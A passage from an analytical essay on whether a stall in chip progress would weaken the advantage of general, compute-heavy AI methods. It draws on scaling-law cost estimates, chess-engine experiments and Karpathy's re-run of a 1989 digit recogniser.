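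In a 2015 essay, the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang considered what a stall would mean for buyers. *The Death of Moore's Law Will Spur Innovation* (Metro, 2015) summarises him as expecting the doubling time for transistor density to stretch from 18 months to 36 or more, some time between 2020 and 2030. *Fifty Years of Moore's Law* (HughPickens.com) quotes his prediction that one day "you will not be able to buy a better computer next year". People would then want better-made machines, and might even hand down an "heirloom laptop" to their children.

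Huang's essay argues from incentives and offers little evidence on prices. It suggests that computers could cost more to buy but less per year of use. For AI chips, this could mean better cooling, easier repairs and more spare memory. Recent Nvidia chips can already replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one.

### What happens when customers need fewer replacements

The argument for cheaper chips assumes that customers keep buying them. The Economist's *Double, double, toil and trouble* describes how better chips used to enlarge the market, and the extra sales paid for research and the next round of factories. If chips stopped improving, customers would have no reason to upgrade, and chipmakers would lose much of the income that pays for new factories.

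The stock model suggests that this loss could be severe, because most AI chips are young. In the example with doubling output and an eight-year life, operators would retire only F/128 of capacity in the first year after the stall. Retirements would reach F/2 in the seventh year and F in the eighth. If customers wanted only to maintain their fleets, factories would at first sell less than 1% of their previous output. Failures would add some demand, but even at 9% a year, replacing the failed chips across the whole stock of 2F would take less than a fifth of F.

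The rise to 8F therefore depends on customers wanting four times as much computing as they had when the stall began. If they wanted only twice as much, longer-lived chips would cut the output needed to maintain the fleet from F to F/2 instead of enlarging the fleet. Chipmakers would have little reason to build more factories, and investors who had paid for the last ones could lose a lot of money.

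In that case, computing could become very cheap for a while. A company that has finished a factory will keep selling chips as long as the price covers its running costs, even if it never recovers the construction costs. Feeley compares the AI boom to earlier ones in railways and long-distance fibre, where many of the first investors lost money but the equipment kept working for decades. A laboratory that still had a budget after such a crash could buy a lot of computing cheaply.

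These low prices wouldn't last indefinitely, because nobody would build another factory until prices rose enough to pay for it. Without better chips, the stock of chips could keep growing only if customers were willing to pay the full cost of more computing every year.

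## Whether further scaling would be worth its cost

The strongest argument that a stall would end the advantage of general methods is that further improvements would eventually cost more than customers would pay for them. Each equal improvement in a general learner takes several times as much compute as the last. Cheaper chips used to offset part of the added cost, but in a stall developers would have to pay all of it.

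### What an 11% improvement costs

A language model's error, or loss, is lower when it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. According to Asterisk's summary of OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%.

Suppose a developer starts with a $100 million training run and increases compute tenfold every two years. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimates that compute per dollar has grown 1.35-fold a year since 2010, or about 1.8-fold every two years. If that continues, each run would cost about 5.5 times as much as the last, rather than ten times as much if compute stopped getting cheaper.

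| Year | Loss (start = 100) | Cost if chips keep improving | Cost if chips stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2 | 89 | $550 million | $1 billion |
| 4 | 79 | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| 6 | 70 | $17 billion | $100 billion |
| 8 | 63 | $91 billion | $1 trillion |

A developer who can spend at most $20 billion on a run gets to year 6 if chips keep improving and year 4 if they stall, so at first the stall sets the developer back only one step. The gap then grows, because $20 billion buys another 11% cut every 7.7 years with improving chips but no further cuts with stalled ones, unless better algorithms supply them.

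Dettmers argues that better GPUs used to cancel the exponential cost of scaling, so linear growth in spending produced linear progress. This was roughly true for a long time. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardware improved about 50,000-fold in the decades after the first neural networks. The networks' compute use grew in proportion, so the cost of running them hardly changed.

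Since around 2012, much of the growth in training compute has come from using more machines for longer. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, trained on two GPUs for five to six days. In 2019, a network called NoisyStudent trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's AI chips. Developers have therefore faced exponentially rising costs for over a decade, and those costs would rise faster if computing stopped getting cheaper.

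### Thompson's estimates of compute against error

Thompson and colleagues studied how much computing power progress had required across the whole field, rather than within one family of models. They reviewed 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text). Few papers reported their compute use, so the team used two rough measures: the number of operations in a single pass through the network, and the "hardware burden", which is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time.

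For each task they fitted a power law,

compute = constant × (1 ÷ error)^α.

A larger α means that the same reduction in error takes more compute. In theory α should be at least 4 for this kind of network. The number of parameters has to grow with the number of training examples, and training compute grows with the product of the two, so compute grows with the square of the data. The error falls at best with the inverse square root of the data, so halving it takes at least four times the data and sixteen times the compute.

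The measured values were much worse. For ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, α was about 9 on the first measure (95% interval: 7 to 13.9) and 14 on the second. It was 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for the other three tasks. Halving the error takes about 500 times the compute when α is 9, and about a million billion times when α is 50.

A small simulation in the same paper shows why general learners need so much data and compute. Only 10 of 1,000 factors affect the outcome. A model that includes only those ten needs 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a model that considers all 1,000 needs 1,500. Regularisation, which penalises the model for using many factors, cuts this to 175 but reduces compute by much less. An "expert" model with nine of the right factors and one wrong one is more accurate than the general model at first, then levels off and falls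 behind. This fits Sutton's second premise, that the gains from built-in knowledge level off, but the general model needs a lot of data and compute before it overtakes the expert one.

Thompson and colleagues then extended the curves. Cutting the ImageNet error from 11.5%, the best at the time, to 5% would take 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion. Cutting the error on COCO, a test of object detection, from 46.7% to 30% would cost about $10¹⁵, which is more than the world economy produces in a year. An exponential curve fitted the data about equally well and gave far higher costs. Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay such sums, and concluded that the cost would push the field to make deep learning much more efficient or move to other machine-learning methods that need less compute.

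### How the projections held up

The projection for object detection failed within two years. By the 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, the best COCO error had fallen to 38.7%. According to the 2020 curve, this should have taken several thousand times more compute, but the revision lists no increase. The revision estimated that reaching 30% error would cost about $1 million, a billionth of the earlier estimate. The revised curve also deserves little trust, because it rests on only 20 models.

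The ImageNet estimate has held up better. The revision puts α at about 12.5 on the first measure, so halving the error takes over 5,000 times as much compute. The best error had fallen to 9% by then, which was the main reason the estimated cost of reaching 5% had dropped to about $1 billion.

Four years later, nobody seems to be close to 5% error. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) claims a record accuracy of 89.3% (10.7% error) under linear probing, in which researchers freeze a trained network and train only a simple classifier on its outputs. *ViT-5* (2026) reaches 86.0% (14% error) by training on ImageNet alone. Both worked under tighter restrictions than the 2022 record of 91%, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Researchers are still interested in the test, which *ViT-5* calls the most widely used benchmark for networks of this type.

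However, the cost of compute doesn't explain this. The 2022 revision estimated that reaching 5% error would take about 10²⁶ operations. The largest training system in Nesov's projection for 2026 could do that in about five days at 20% of its peak speed. Companies had the compute but used it for language models. More compute might not have been enough anyway, because it couldn't remove the error caused by any wrong labels in the test.

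The broader forecast, that costs would push the field towards methods that need less compute, has not come true so far. Methods became more efficient, but by Epoch AI's estimate the compute used to train leading language models still grew about 10,000-fold between 2020 and late 2026. Thompson and colleagues were right that progress on these tests was expensive, but they underestimated how much companies would pay for progress on other tasks.

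In a forum thread on *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, the writer Gwern raised a different objection, that the 2020 version ignored a dozen earlier papers on scaling. The 2022 revision discusses such research and gives a good reason to be cautious about it. Researchers often measure scaling by training small and large versions of one design. If the small versions are unusually bad, the design seems to gain a lot from compute even though its largest version is ordinary. The scaling curve for an image network called NASNet predicted an error of 6.85% with the compute of one of the largest vision models, over two percentage points better than the record, but no such result appeared. The 11% figure for language models comes from the same kind of experiment, so the true cost of progress could be higher than in the table above.

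### Constantin's scenarios from 2023

In an Asterisk article, Sarah Constantin considers several ways growth in compute might slow. The table below lists her growth figures, and its last column applies the 11% rule to them.

| Scenario | Growth by 2030 | Growth by 2040 | Fall in loss by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory speed limits training | 3-fold | 17-fold | 13% |
| Chips stop getting faster in 2030 and developers don't add more | 100-fold | 100-fold | 21% |
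| Memory limits ease and stacked chips keep improving | 100- to 1,000-fold | up to 100,000-fold | up to 44% |

The forecast of GPT-5 in 2040 comes from the memory limit. Constantin assumed that a six-month training run already spent about two and a half months moving data, and that developers would let this time double at most. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate of fivefold a year, compute passed her limit for 2030 in about eight months and her limit for 2040 in less than two years. By late 2026 compute had grown more than 200-fold, well within the most optimistic scenario's range for 2030.

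She was right that if the chips themselves didn't improve fast enough, continued growth would require developers to use many more of them and spend much more money, and developers have done both.

Constantin also described a future of small models for particular tasks, and this part has proved more accurate. Her example was Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that took three hours and less than $100 to train. It performed about as well as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, though such models were less flexible and weaker at reasoning. In that future, good performance would depend on having the right data for each task, and companies would have less reason to build ever larger models.

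Dettmers (2026) reports a more recent example in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*. His team used 19 GPU-days of computing to generate about 7,000 training examples from a single software project. For each example, they picked a function in working code, told the model GLM 4.5-Air that there was a bug somewhere, and recorded what it did. They then trained a model with 32 billion parameters on the examples. He says the new model matched GLM 4.5-Air on that project and could surpass it with enough data. The team added some expert knowledge, in the form of 51 common types of bug, but the new model still learned from examples rather than rules.

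Alpaca also learned partly from text another language model wrote. Small models like these are cheap partly because somebody else has already paid for a more general one. If scaling stopped, developers could keep making small models from existing general ones, but the general models would improve more slowly.

### Dettmers's forecast of one or two more years

In December 2025 Dettmers predicted that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left before further improvements became physically infeasible. The prediction depends partly on his claim that GPUs have stopped improving, which is too strong. The one-year version runs out in December 2026. The largest technology companies were then planning to raise their capital spending again in 2027. That doesn't refute him, because companies can keep building after the returns have fallen, and the two-year version can't be proved wrong until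 the end of 2027.

Using the unused chip capacity that Dan Fu pointed to on The MAD Podcast would reduce the loss only slightly, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Doubling the share of a chip's speed that a training run uses would cut the loss by about 3.5%.

Dettmers's argument about competition is better. He writes that if research and software bring larger gains than scaling does, expensive hardware becomes "a liability and not an asset". He points to the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai, which in his view reached the level of the leading models with far fewer resources. For programming, he preferred Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. His preference is weak evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A company that spends ten times as much to lower its model's loss by 11% is at a disadvantage if a rival gets the same improvement from a better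 training method.

Large models are currently cheapest to run for providers with many users. Dettmers thinks software that runs models efficiently for small numbers of users could remove this advantage for models of around 300 billion parameters. The companies that had spent the most on computing could then lose a lot of money, but the competitors who gained would also be using general learning methods.

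### Whether a lower loss is worth more money

All these arguments depend on how loss relates to value, which the scaling law doesn't specify. An exponent of 0.05 for language models corresponds to an α of 20, which is steeper than the 12.5 for ImageNet, though the comparison is rough because the two errors measure different things. Companies put far more money into language models despite the steeper curve, presumably because they expected a better language model to be worth much more than a better image classifier.

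A small fall in loss can matter a lot to users. According to outside estimates in Constantin's article, GPT-4 took 60 to 150 times as much compute as GPT-3. By the 11% rule, that lowers the loss by only 19 to 22%, but GPT-4 was much better at programming problems and at the bar exam. (Some of the improvement may have come from better data and training methods.)

Long tasks are one reason for this. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, one mistake ruins the task, and mistakes fall in proportion to the loss. Cutting the loss by 11% four times then raises the success rate from 37% to 53% on a 100-step task, and from 0.7% to 4.3% on a 500-step task. But those four cuts take 10,000 times the compute, and a customer who needs only short answers might hardly notice them.

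Developers' revenue is a more direct test, because it shows what customers will pay. Suppose a developer replaces a $1 billion training run with a $10 billion one, keeps half of its sales revenue after paying to run the model, and has one year before rivals catch up. To break even, the larger run has to bring in $18 billion in extra sales. If chips had improved for two years before the larger run, it would cost about $5.5 billion, and $9 billion in extra sales would be enough. After one more tenfold increase, the developer needs $180 billion in extra sales without better chips and about $49 billion with them.

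Even very fast revenue growth wouldn't show that the next training run would be worth its cost. Revenue comes from models that developers have already trained, and it also depends on better training methods and useful software around the model. Competition makes revenue harder to interpret. If customers choose the best model available, a small lead can win a developer a lot of business even though the improvement is worth little to each customer. Every developer then has a reason to scale, and the industry as a whole can spend more than it gets back.

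The rise in chip rents during 2026 is some indirect evidence that further scaling would be worth its cost, because it shows that extra computing was worth more to customers than its old price. Dettmers himself thought it reasonable to build data centres because people were using trained models more. But rents don't show how much of the demand was for training models rather than running them, and some of the customers were spending investors' money. Google, Meta and Amazon, which had negative cash flow, were also building partly in the hope of future revenue.

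### What could replace scaling

If chips stalled, rising costs would eventually make developers stop scaling, but a different kind of method wouldn't necessarily take over. According to *The computational limits of deep learning*, a summary of Thompson's project by MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), deep learning could become less compute-intensive, or the field could move to other, more efficient techniques. General methods would stay ahead in the first case, and they could in the second if the new technique were also a general learner.

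A general model that is already trained doesn't get worse when scaling stops, so a hand-built rival still has to beat it on quality or cost. Some alternatives can already compete on cost. The 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* cites a study of text classification in which non-neural methods ran more than 23 times faster, with a 5% drop in performance. Many companies would accept that for sorting routine messages. The revision also mentions the recognition of known objects, such as vehicles, where systems with built-in engineering and physics knowledge had already outperformed deep learning. Both tasks are narrow, and the non-neural text classifiers performed better only when data was scarce.

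Dettmers's early work on coding models gives a better idea of how a stall might help hand-written improvements. In 2024 he was testing a model with 8 billion parameters on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs from software projects. The model solved almost none of them, often because it misspelled function names. He wrote a program that matched each misspelled name to the nearest real one, and the score rose to 7%. He then made sure that every command to a software tool ended correctly, which raised it to 14%. More fixes of this kind brought it to 24%, close to the 25% that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at the time.

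The newer Qwen 3 models then made mostly correct tool calls on their own, so fixes like these no longer addressed the main problem. His fixes would have stayed useful for much longer if better models had stopped coming. But Qwen 3 may have improved because of better data or training rather than more compute, in which case a stall in chip progress would not have kept his fixes useful.

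## Which method wins when the amount of compute is fixed

If compute stopped growing, whether hand-written improvements like Dettmers's stayed useful would depend on which method was ahead at that point and whether the other could still catch up. A made-up example helps separate these two questions, and a few experiments on fixed hardware give some idea of how realistic the example is.

### A simple model of the crossover point

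Suppose a general method's error on some task falls with compute, C, according to

error = C^(−0.1),

where C is in arbitrary units. A knowledge-engineered system does the same task with an error of 0.30, however much compute it gets. The general method draws level when C^(−0.1) = 0.30, so the crossover point is C = (1 ÷ 0.30)^10, or about 170,000.

If compute stops growing at 10,000, the general method has an error of 0.40 and the engineered system stays ahead. By 1,000,000, the general method's error has fallen to 0.25 and it is already ahead, so it stays ahead if compute stops growing there.

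Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the crossover point. If engineers cut their system's error by one-sixth, from 0.30 to 0.25, the general method needs about six times as much compute to match it, or 1.05 million units instead of 170,000. If the error stays at 0.30 but the exponent is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the crossover point rises to about 29 billion units. Anyone who forecasts when a general method will catch up could therefore easily be wrong by many years, even if they know roughly how both methods behave.

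### When both methods keep improving

The example so far assumes that performance improves only through more compute. But researchers also find better algorithms, which let a general method do more with the same chips and so have the same effect as multiplying C. If algorithms improve threefold a year, which is Epoch AI's central estimate in its work on training runs, a fixed compute of 10,000 is equivalent to 30,000 after one year and 90,000 after two. The general method then passes the engineered system after about 2.6 years, without any new chips.

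Engineers can also keep improving their system. The table shows how long the general method takes to overtake theirs, assuming a starting compute of 10,000, a fixed budget, and algorithms that improve threefold a year.

| Yearly fall in the engineered system's error | Chips improve 1.4× a year | Chips stall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 5% | 3.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 12% | 18 years | never |

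Better algorithms alone cut the general method's error by 10.4% a year, and better chips raise this to 13.4%. A stall in chip progress changes the eventual winner only if the engineers' own rate of progress falls between those two figures. Below 10.4%, the stall only delays the general method's win, and above 13.4%, the general method would never catch up even with better chips.

Hardware matters far more if algorithms don't improve. The general method then needs 8.4 years of improving chips to match an engineered system that stays at 0.30, and if chips stop improving, it never catches up. The optimistic answer therefore depends mostly on the threefold figure, which comes from language models. Chess offers a rare chance to measure how much programs can improve on the same machine.

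### Deep Blue and the word "ultimately"

A chess program has two main parts. A search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores the positions the search reaches. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second. Sutton treats its victory as a win for massive search over human knowledge of chess.

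Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer who describes himself as an outsider to the field, objects that Deep Blue won with both search and expert knowledge. Its evaluation function used about 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge. For example, a rook is usually worth more on a file (a column of the board) with no pawns in its way, so Deep Blue gave it a bonus there. It gave the rook about half that bonus if the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn and so might soon leave the file. Its designers considered this half-bonus rule critical in the second game against Kasparov. They added many other features after experts studied games that earlier versions lost.

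The designers' accounts support Nielsen. Murray Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list five reasons for Deep Blue's victory: a chip that could search by itself, a massively parallel system, a strong emphasis on extending the search, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. At least the last two depend on human chess knowledge. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalls that the team emphasised speed at first, and that he had wanted to see what would happen if an older kind of chess machine ran a thousand times faster. The 480 finished chips also had room for a large amount of chess knowledge.

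Deep Blue is a poor example of a general method beating an engineered one, because it combined search with expert knowledge. Sutton could still say that search made the difference, since other programs also had expert knowledge and didn't beat Kasparov. We can't tell from this evidence how Deep Blue would have done with a much simpler evaluation function.

Nielsen's other objection is about time. Sutton wrote that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, and Nielsen points out that this could mean five years or a hundred. A researcher choosing a method for the next decade can't do much with it. In the crossover model, the wait is

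years = ln(crossover point ÷ present compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective compute),

where effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a general method needs a million times more compute and effective compute grows 1.4-fold a year, the wait is 41 years. If growth stops, "ultimately" never comes.

Nielsen thought Moore's law would continue to fade, and that Sutton's lesson would lose force with it, but he guessed that computing per dollar might still improve a millionfold or more over the next few decades. A millionfold improvement takes 41 years at 1.4-fold a year, so his guess was a little generous but not absurd.

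Nielsen also guessed that a self-taught program like AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, though he said he had no evidence. If he is right, chess was below the crossover point in 1997 and a hybrid was the right choice.

### A modern chess program at 1990s speeds

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, by the LessWrong writer hippke (2021), followed up an earlier experiment that bears on this guess. In that experiment, Stockfish 8, a 2016 program with a hand-written evaluation function, played about 10,000 games against slower copies of itself and against older programs. Each reduction in speed stood for an older computer, and benchmark figures linked the speeds to particular processors.

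On chess's Elo scale, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available game points, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. At the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994, Stockfish 8 had an estimated rating of 2,850, about the same as Kasparov's. A similar PC from 1995 could search only about 6,000 positions a second with Stockfish 8, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Stockfish 8 needed at most 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the best programs of the time.

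The ratings are rough. The matches used a simulated 486 with a gigabyte of memory, far more than a real one would have had. The Stockfish developers also warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare, so it is difficult to place a program on the same scale as Kasparov. But an error of 100 or 200 points would shift the result by only a few years.

The experiment included Leela Chess Zero, which uses a large neural network and follows AlphaZero's approach. It reached about 3,000 points at the speed of a 200 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8, whose evaluation is handwritten, reached the same level with about half the compute. The handwritten evaluation was therefore more efficient on slow machines, as the crossover model would predict, but the advantage was small.

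A learned program could have played better than Kasparov on a PC from about 1997, but Nielsen is probably right that nobody could have trained it then. The test covered only the compute needed to play. Training such a network to find a good evaluation function takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it, and Leela's developers trained theirs on modern hardware.

If computing stopped getting cheaper, laboratories would still have today's machines. They could keep training networks and finding better algorithms, and users could run the results on whatever machines they owned.

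### Old chess programs on new computers

hippke then tried the opposite, giving old programs new hardware. Rebel 6 was one of the strongest programs of the mid-1990s, with a rating of 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 13, from 2021, has a rating of 3,630 on a modern PC. In 1,911 games on equal modern hardware, Rebel managed 18 draws and no wins.

That result implies a gap of 941 points, which puts Rebel at 2,689 on the new machine. About 200 times more compute raised Rebel's rating by 274 points, or 23% of the original 1,215-point gap. hippke credits the remaining 77% to better algorithms.

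Each doubling of compute helps less than the one before, so it is easy to read too much into the 77%. In tests by other people of Houdini 3, a 2013 program, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added about 300 points, while going from 2 million to 4 million added 79. In one test of Stockfish 8 on a fast computer, halving the thinking time lowered its rating by only 14 points. Hardware looks less important in the Rebel test partly because Rebel already had enough compute that adding more helped little.

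Measuring progress by the compute needed to play equally well avoids this problem. Stockfish 13 played about as well searching 20,000 positions per move as Rebel did searching 16 million. That is about 800 times fewer positions, or an improvement of about 1.3-fold a year over roughly 25 years.

For a more recent pair, hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster in the eight years between them. That speed-up closed half of the gap between the two programs' ratings on a list that includes many other programs, or 30% of the larger gap measured in Stockfish's own test matches. These were games of 30 seconds or less, so the result might be different at tournament speeds.

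A 32-fold gain in eight years is about 1.5-fold a year. Algorithms improved faster than the hardware, but at well under half the rate assumed in the model. If computing stopped getting cheaper, the general method in the example would take about seven years to overtake the engineered system at 1.5-fold a year and almost eleven at 1.3-fold, which is a long time for a company that has to choose a method now.

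SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula, show a pattern similar to chess. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran 20-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on 20-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. SAT solvers are mostly the product of human insight into search, not training, so engineered methods can also improve a great deal when hardware doesn't. The flat line at 0.30 in the first version of the model understated how much they can improve.

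### Handwritten and learned evaluation in Stockfish

Stockfish is a more direct test because its developers added a small neural network as an alternative way to score positions in August 2020 but kept the search the same. Until then, it had scored positions with chess concepts that experts wrote by hand and tuned through huge numbers of test games.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE) trained on millions of positions that a moderate-depth search had already scored. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the program recalculates only part of the network after each move. This makes it fast enough to run on an ordinary processor without a GPU.

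They then played the two versions against each other with equal time and hardware. Over 60,000 games on one processor thread, the network version scored 63% of the points, an advantage of 93 Elo. Over 40,000 games with eight threads and twice the time, its advantage was 89 Elo. Its advantage was about as large with roughly a sixteenth of the processor time, whereas a method that wins only when compute is plentiful would be expected to do worse with less.

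Stockfish's neural network version searched more than 50 million positions a second, about half as many as the previous version, according to Copeland in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. It made up for this by evaluating each position better. A commentator in *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* also found the new version extremely impressive on much weaker hardware than the tournament's, though only in his own informal matches.

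The handwritten evaluation lasted another three years, but the program used it less and less. By the end, it was used only for positions that a large difference in material had nearly decided, where its speed mattered more than its accuracy. The developers removed it in August 2023. According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, it made up about a quarter of the code, and deleting it weakened the program by about 2 Elo over 100,000 games. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post quoting the project's wiki, puts the old evaluation about 250 Elo behind the network.

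Some of that gap must come from where the developers spent their time. They had little reason to keep improving a handwritten evaluation function that they hardly used, so we don't know how good it could have become. The first comparison, in August 2020, is better evidence because the handwritten function had been tuned for years and the network was new.

Chess had therefore passed the crossover point for evaluation on ordinary processors by 2020, so the handwritten version would not have come back if computing had stopped getting cheaper then. If that had happened in the 1990s, the handwritten version might have stayed in use much longer, because developers need so much compute to find out which ideas work. The 60,000-game test would take about three weeks on a single modern processor core. It would have taken over ten years on a PC from 1995, which runs Stockfish more than 200 times slower.

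### Small networks, large networks and chess knowledge

Even if a small network beats handwritten rules, a larger network may not beat the small one when the time per move is fixed, because it leaves less time for searching. Stockfish has stayed with fairly small networks that run on ordinary processors, while Leela uses a much larger one and searches far fewer positions.

So far the small networks seem to be winning. The Stockfish developers wrote when they released version 18 in 2026 that Stockfish continued to dominate tournaments between chess programs, searching over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. They also wrote that it was stronger than any human even on old or low-end machines. These are the developers' own claims, but tournament results are public and would be hard to misrepresent.

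But the small network depends on the large one for training data. Version 18 trained on over 100 billion positions that Leela had scored. For version 19, also from 2026, the Stockfish developers used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored them all with a strong Leela network. Stockfish uses little compute during a game because its developers and Leela's have already used so much on training. Freezing the compute per move would hardly slow this process down, though freezing all compute might.

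A network can also be too small. When the Stockfish developers removed the handwritten evaluation in version 16.1, they added a second, even smaller network for positions that were easy to judge. They dropped it in version 19 because it had done badly in some positions, and the extra speed didn't make up for the lost accuracy.

Human knowledge has meanwhile returned through the network's inputs. The 2020 network took only basic information about the position as input. Version 18 added inputs that describe which pieces are under threat, and version 19 removed some of these and added inputs for pairs of pawns. The network could in principle work out threats from the positions of the pieces, but doing so would use part of its limited capacity. Each of the two releases gained up to about 45 Elo, but both also contained many other changes, so it is unclear how much the new inputs contributed.

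Learning beat handwritten scoring on the same hardware. But when compute per move was tightly limited, people still found it worthwhile to choose some of the program's inputs themselves, though they no longer set the value of a threat by hand.

### The 1989 digit recogniser with modern methods

Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so progress there may not carry over to tasks such as recognising images. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried a similar experiment on a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network had 9,760 parameters. Training it took three days on the original Sun workstation and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

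The original images were lost, so Karpathy made a substitute from a later collection of digits called MNIST. He shrank its images to 16 by 16 pixels and took 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. LeCun's team had reported an error of 5.0%, and the re-run gave 4.09%. He then added modern methods one at a time. Each of the four additions in the table includes the changes above it.

| Version | Training images | Passes through the data | Test error |
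|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 design, re-run | 7,291 | 23 | 4.09% |
| Add a modern loss function | 7,291 | 23 | 4.38% |
| Add a modern training algorithm (AdamW) | 7,291 | 23 | 3.59% |
| Add slightly shifted copies of the images | 7,291 | 60 | 2.19% |
| Add dropout and simpler artificial neurons | 7,291 | 80 | 1.59% |
| 1989 design with more data | 50,000 | 100 | 2.74% |
| Modern methods with more data | 50,000 | not given | 1.25% |

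(Dropout means switching off random parts of the network during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual images.)

On this task, three decades of new methods cut the error by about 60% without making the trained network any slower to use. The modern version needed about 3.5 times as much training, with 80 passes through the data instead of 23. The old design still made more mistakes than the modern version when it was given more data and about 30 times the original amount of training.

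But Karpathy tried several other modern techniques and found little further improvement. Some of the most important inventions since 1989, such as connections that skip over layers, mainly help much larger networks. He concluded that even if he had taken everything he knew back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, a 2025 interview, Karpathy said that algorithms, data, hardware and software had contributed about equally to progress.

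The test also benefited from hindsight. Researchers developed dropout and AdamW after computers had become far more powerful, when they could try many ideas that failed. A laboratory stuck with a 1989 workstation might have found the same methods much later or not at all. The chess experiments also relied on hindsight, so all of these experiments probably overestimate how much progress people would have made if hardware had stopped improving back then. They may be a better guide to a stall today, because researchers would keep the large amounts of compute they already use to test ideas.

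Karpathy's experiment includes one comparison between networks with more and less built-in structure. He built a tiny vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, with about as many parameters and operations as LeCun's network. It couldn't match LeCun's network. AI Engineer (2026) notes that a transformer lacks the assumptions about space that convolution builds into networks like LeCun's, so it has to learn more from the data. Every version in the experiment learned from examples, so the results don't compare a general method with handwritten rules.

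Transformers such as ViT-5 have been very successful on full-sized images, with far more data and compute. The ranking of the two kinds of network can therefore reverse as compute grows. LeCun's digits involve far less compute than that reversal requires.

### Tasks that may still be below the crossover in 2026

Few studies outside games seem to have measured crossover points directly, so it is hard to say with confidence where engineered systems would still win in 2026. They would clearly not win at chess, translation or general image recognition. Earlier examples where engineered methods stayed competitive, such as recognising known vehicles or sorting routine messages with little data, are narrow and several years old.

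The most extreme case comes from Nielsen, who noted that nobody uses deep learning to make a pocket calculator or an operating system, and thought it would take decades if it ever happened. In the crossover model, a calculator has zero error. A general method whose error follows a power law approaches zero error as compute grows but never reaches it, so there is no crossover point.

Nielsen thinks that excluding calculators from AI defines the problem away, because only the tasks that handwritten methods do badly would then count as AI. That's a fair point, but Sutton was advising AI researchers, few of whom were trying to improve calculators. Language models also now write a lot of ordinary software, which computers then run without the model. Learning can therefore take over the work of writing a program even where a learned model would be a terrible substitute for the program itself.

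Physics is a more interesting case because the task does need learning. In lattice field theory, physicists calculate the behaviour of particles on a grid of points. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who wrote that conventional deep learning was close to hopeless on some of these problems but worked once researchers built in the symmetries. A symmetry is a change that makes no difference to the physics, such as shifting the whole grid by one step. With that symmetry built in, a network can learn from one example what it would otherwise have to learn separately for every shifted copy.

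Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and gave protein folding and computer graphics as further examples. He suggested that Sutton's lesson applies more where people's knowledge of a task is weak or hard to express mathematically. This seems a better guide to where the lesson applies than the task's difficulty. Experts found it very hard to say precisely why one chess position is better than another, whereas physicists can write down an exactly true symmetry in one line.

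These systems learn everything except the symmetry, so they are closer to Stockfish with its threat inputs than to a set of handwritten rules. Nielsen's examples are a few years old, and larger models may have overtaken some of them since. Cranmer put a question mark after his suggestion that learning without the symmetry takes exponentially more data and compute.

If he is right that the compute required grows exponentially, a stall would make little difference to these problems, because a general method would not have reached the crossover point within any useful time even if chips had kept improving. A stall would most affect tasks where a general method needs perhaps ten or a hundred times the compute it has. With a fixed budget and no better algorithms, chips that improved 1.4-fold a year would close a tenfold gap in about seven years and a hundredfold gap in about fourteen. In a stall,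 closing those gaps would require better algorithms or more spending.

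## Expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s, when computing was scarce

Computers in the 1970s were so slow that most tasks AI researchers cared about must have been far below the crossover point. If scarce compute favours built-in knowledge, programs based on it should have done well then. The best-known AI programs of the time were indeed expert systems, which apply rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists such as doctors or engineers. But other resources were scarce too.

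### Slow machines that kept getting cheaper

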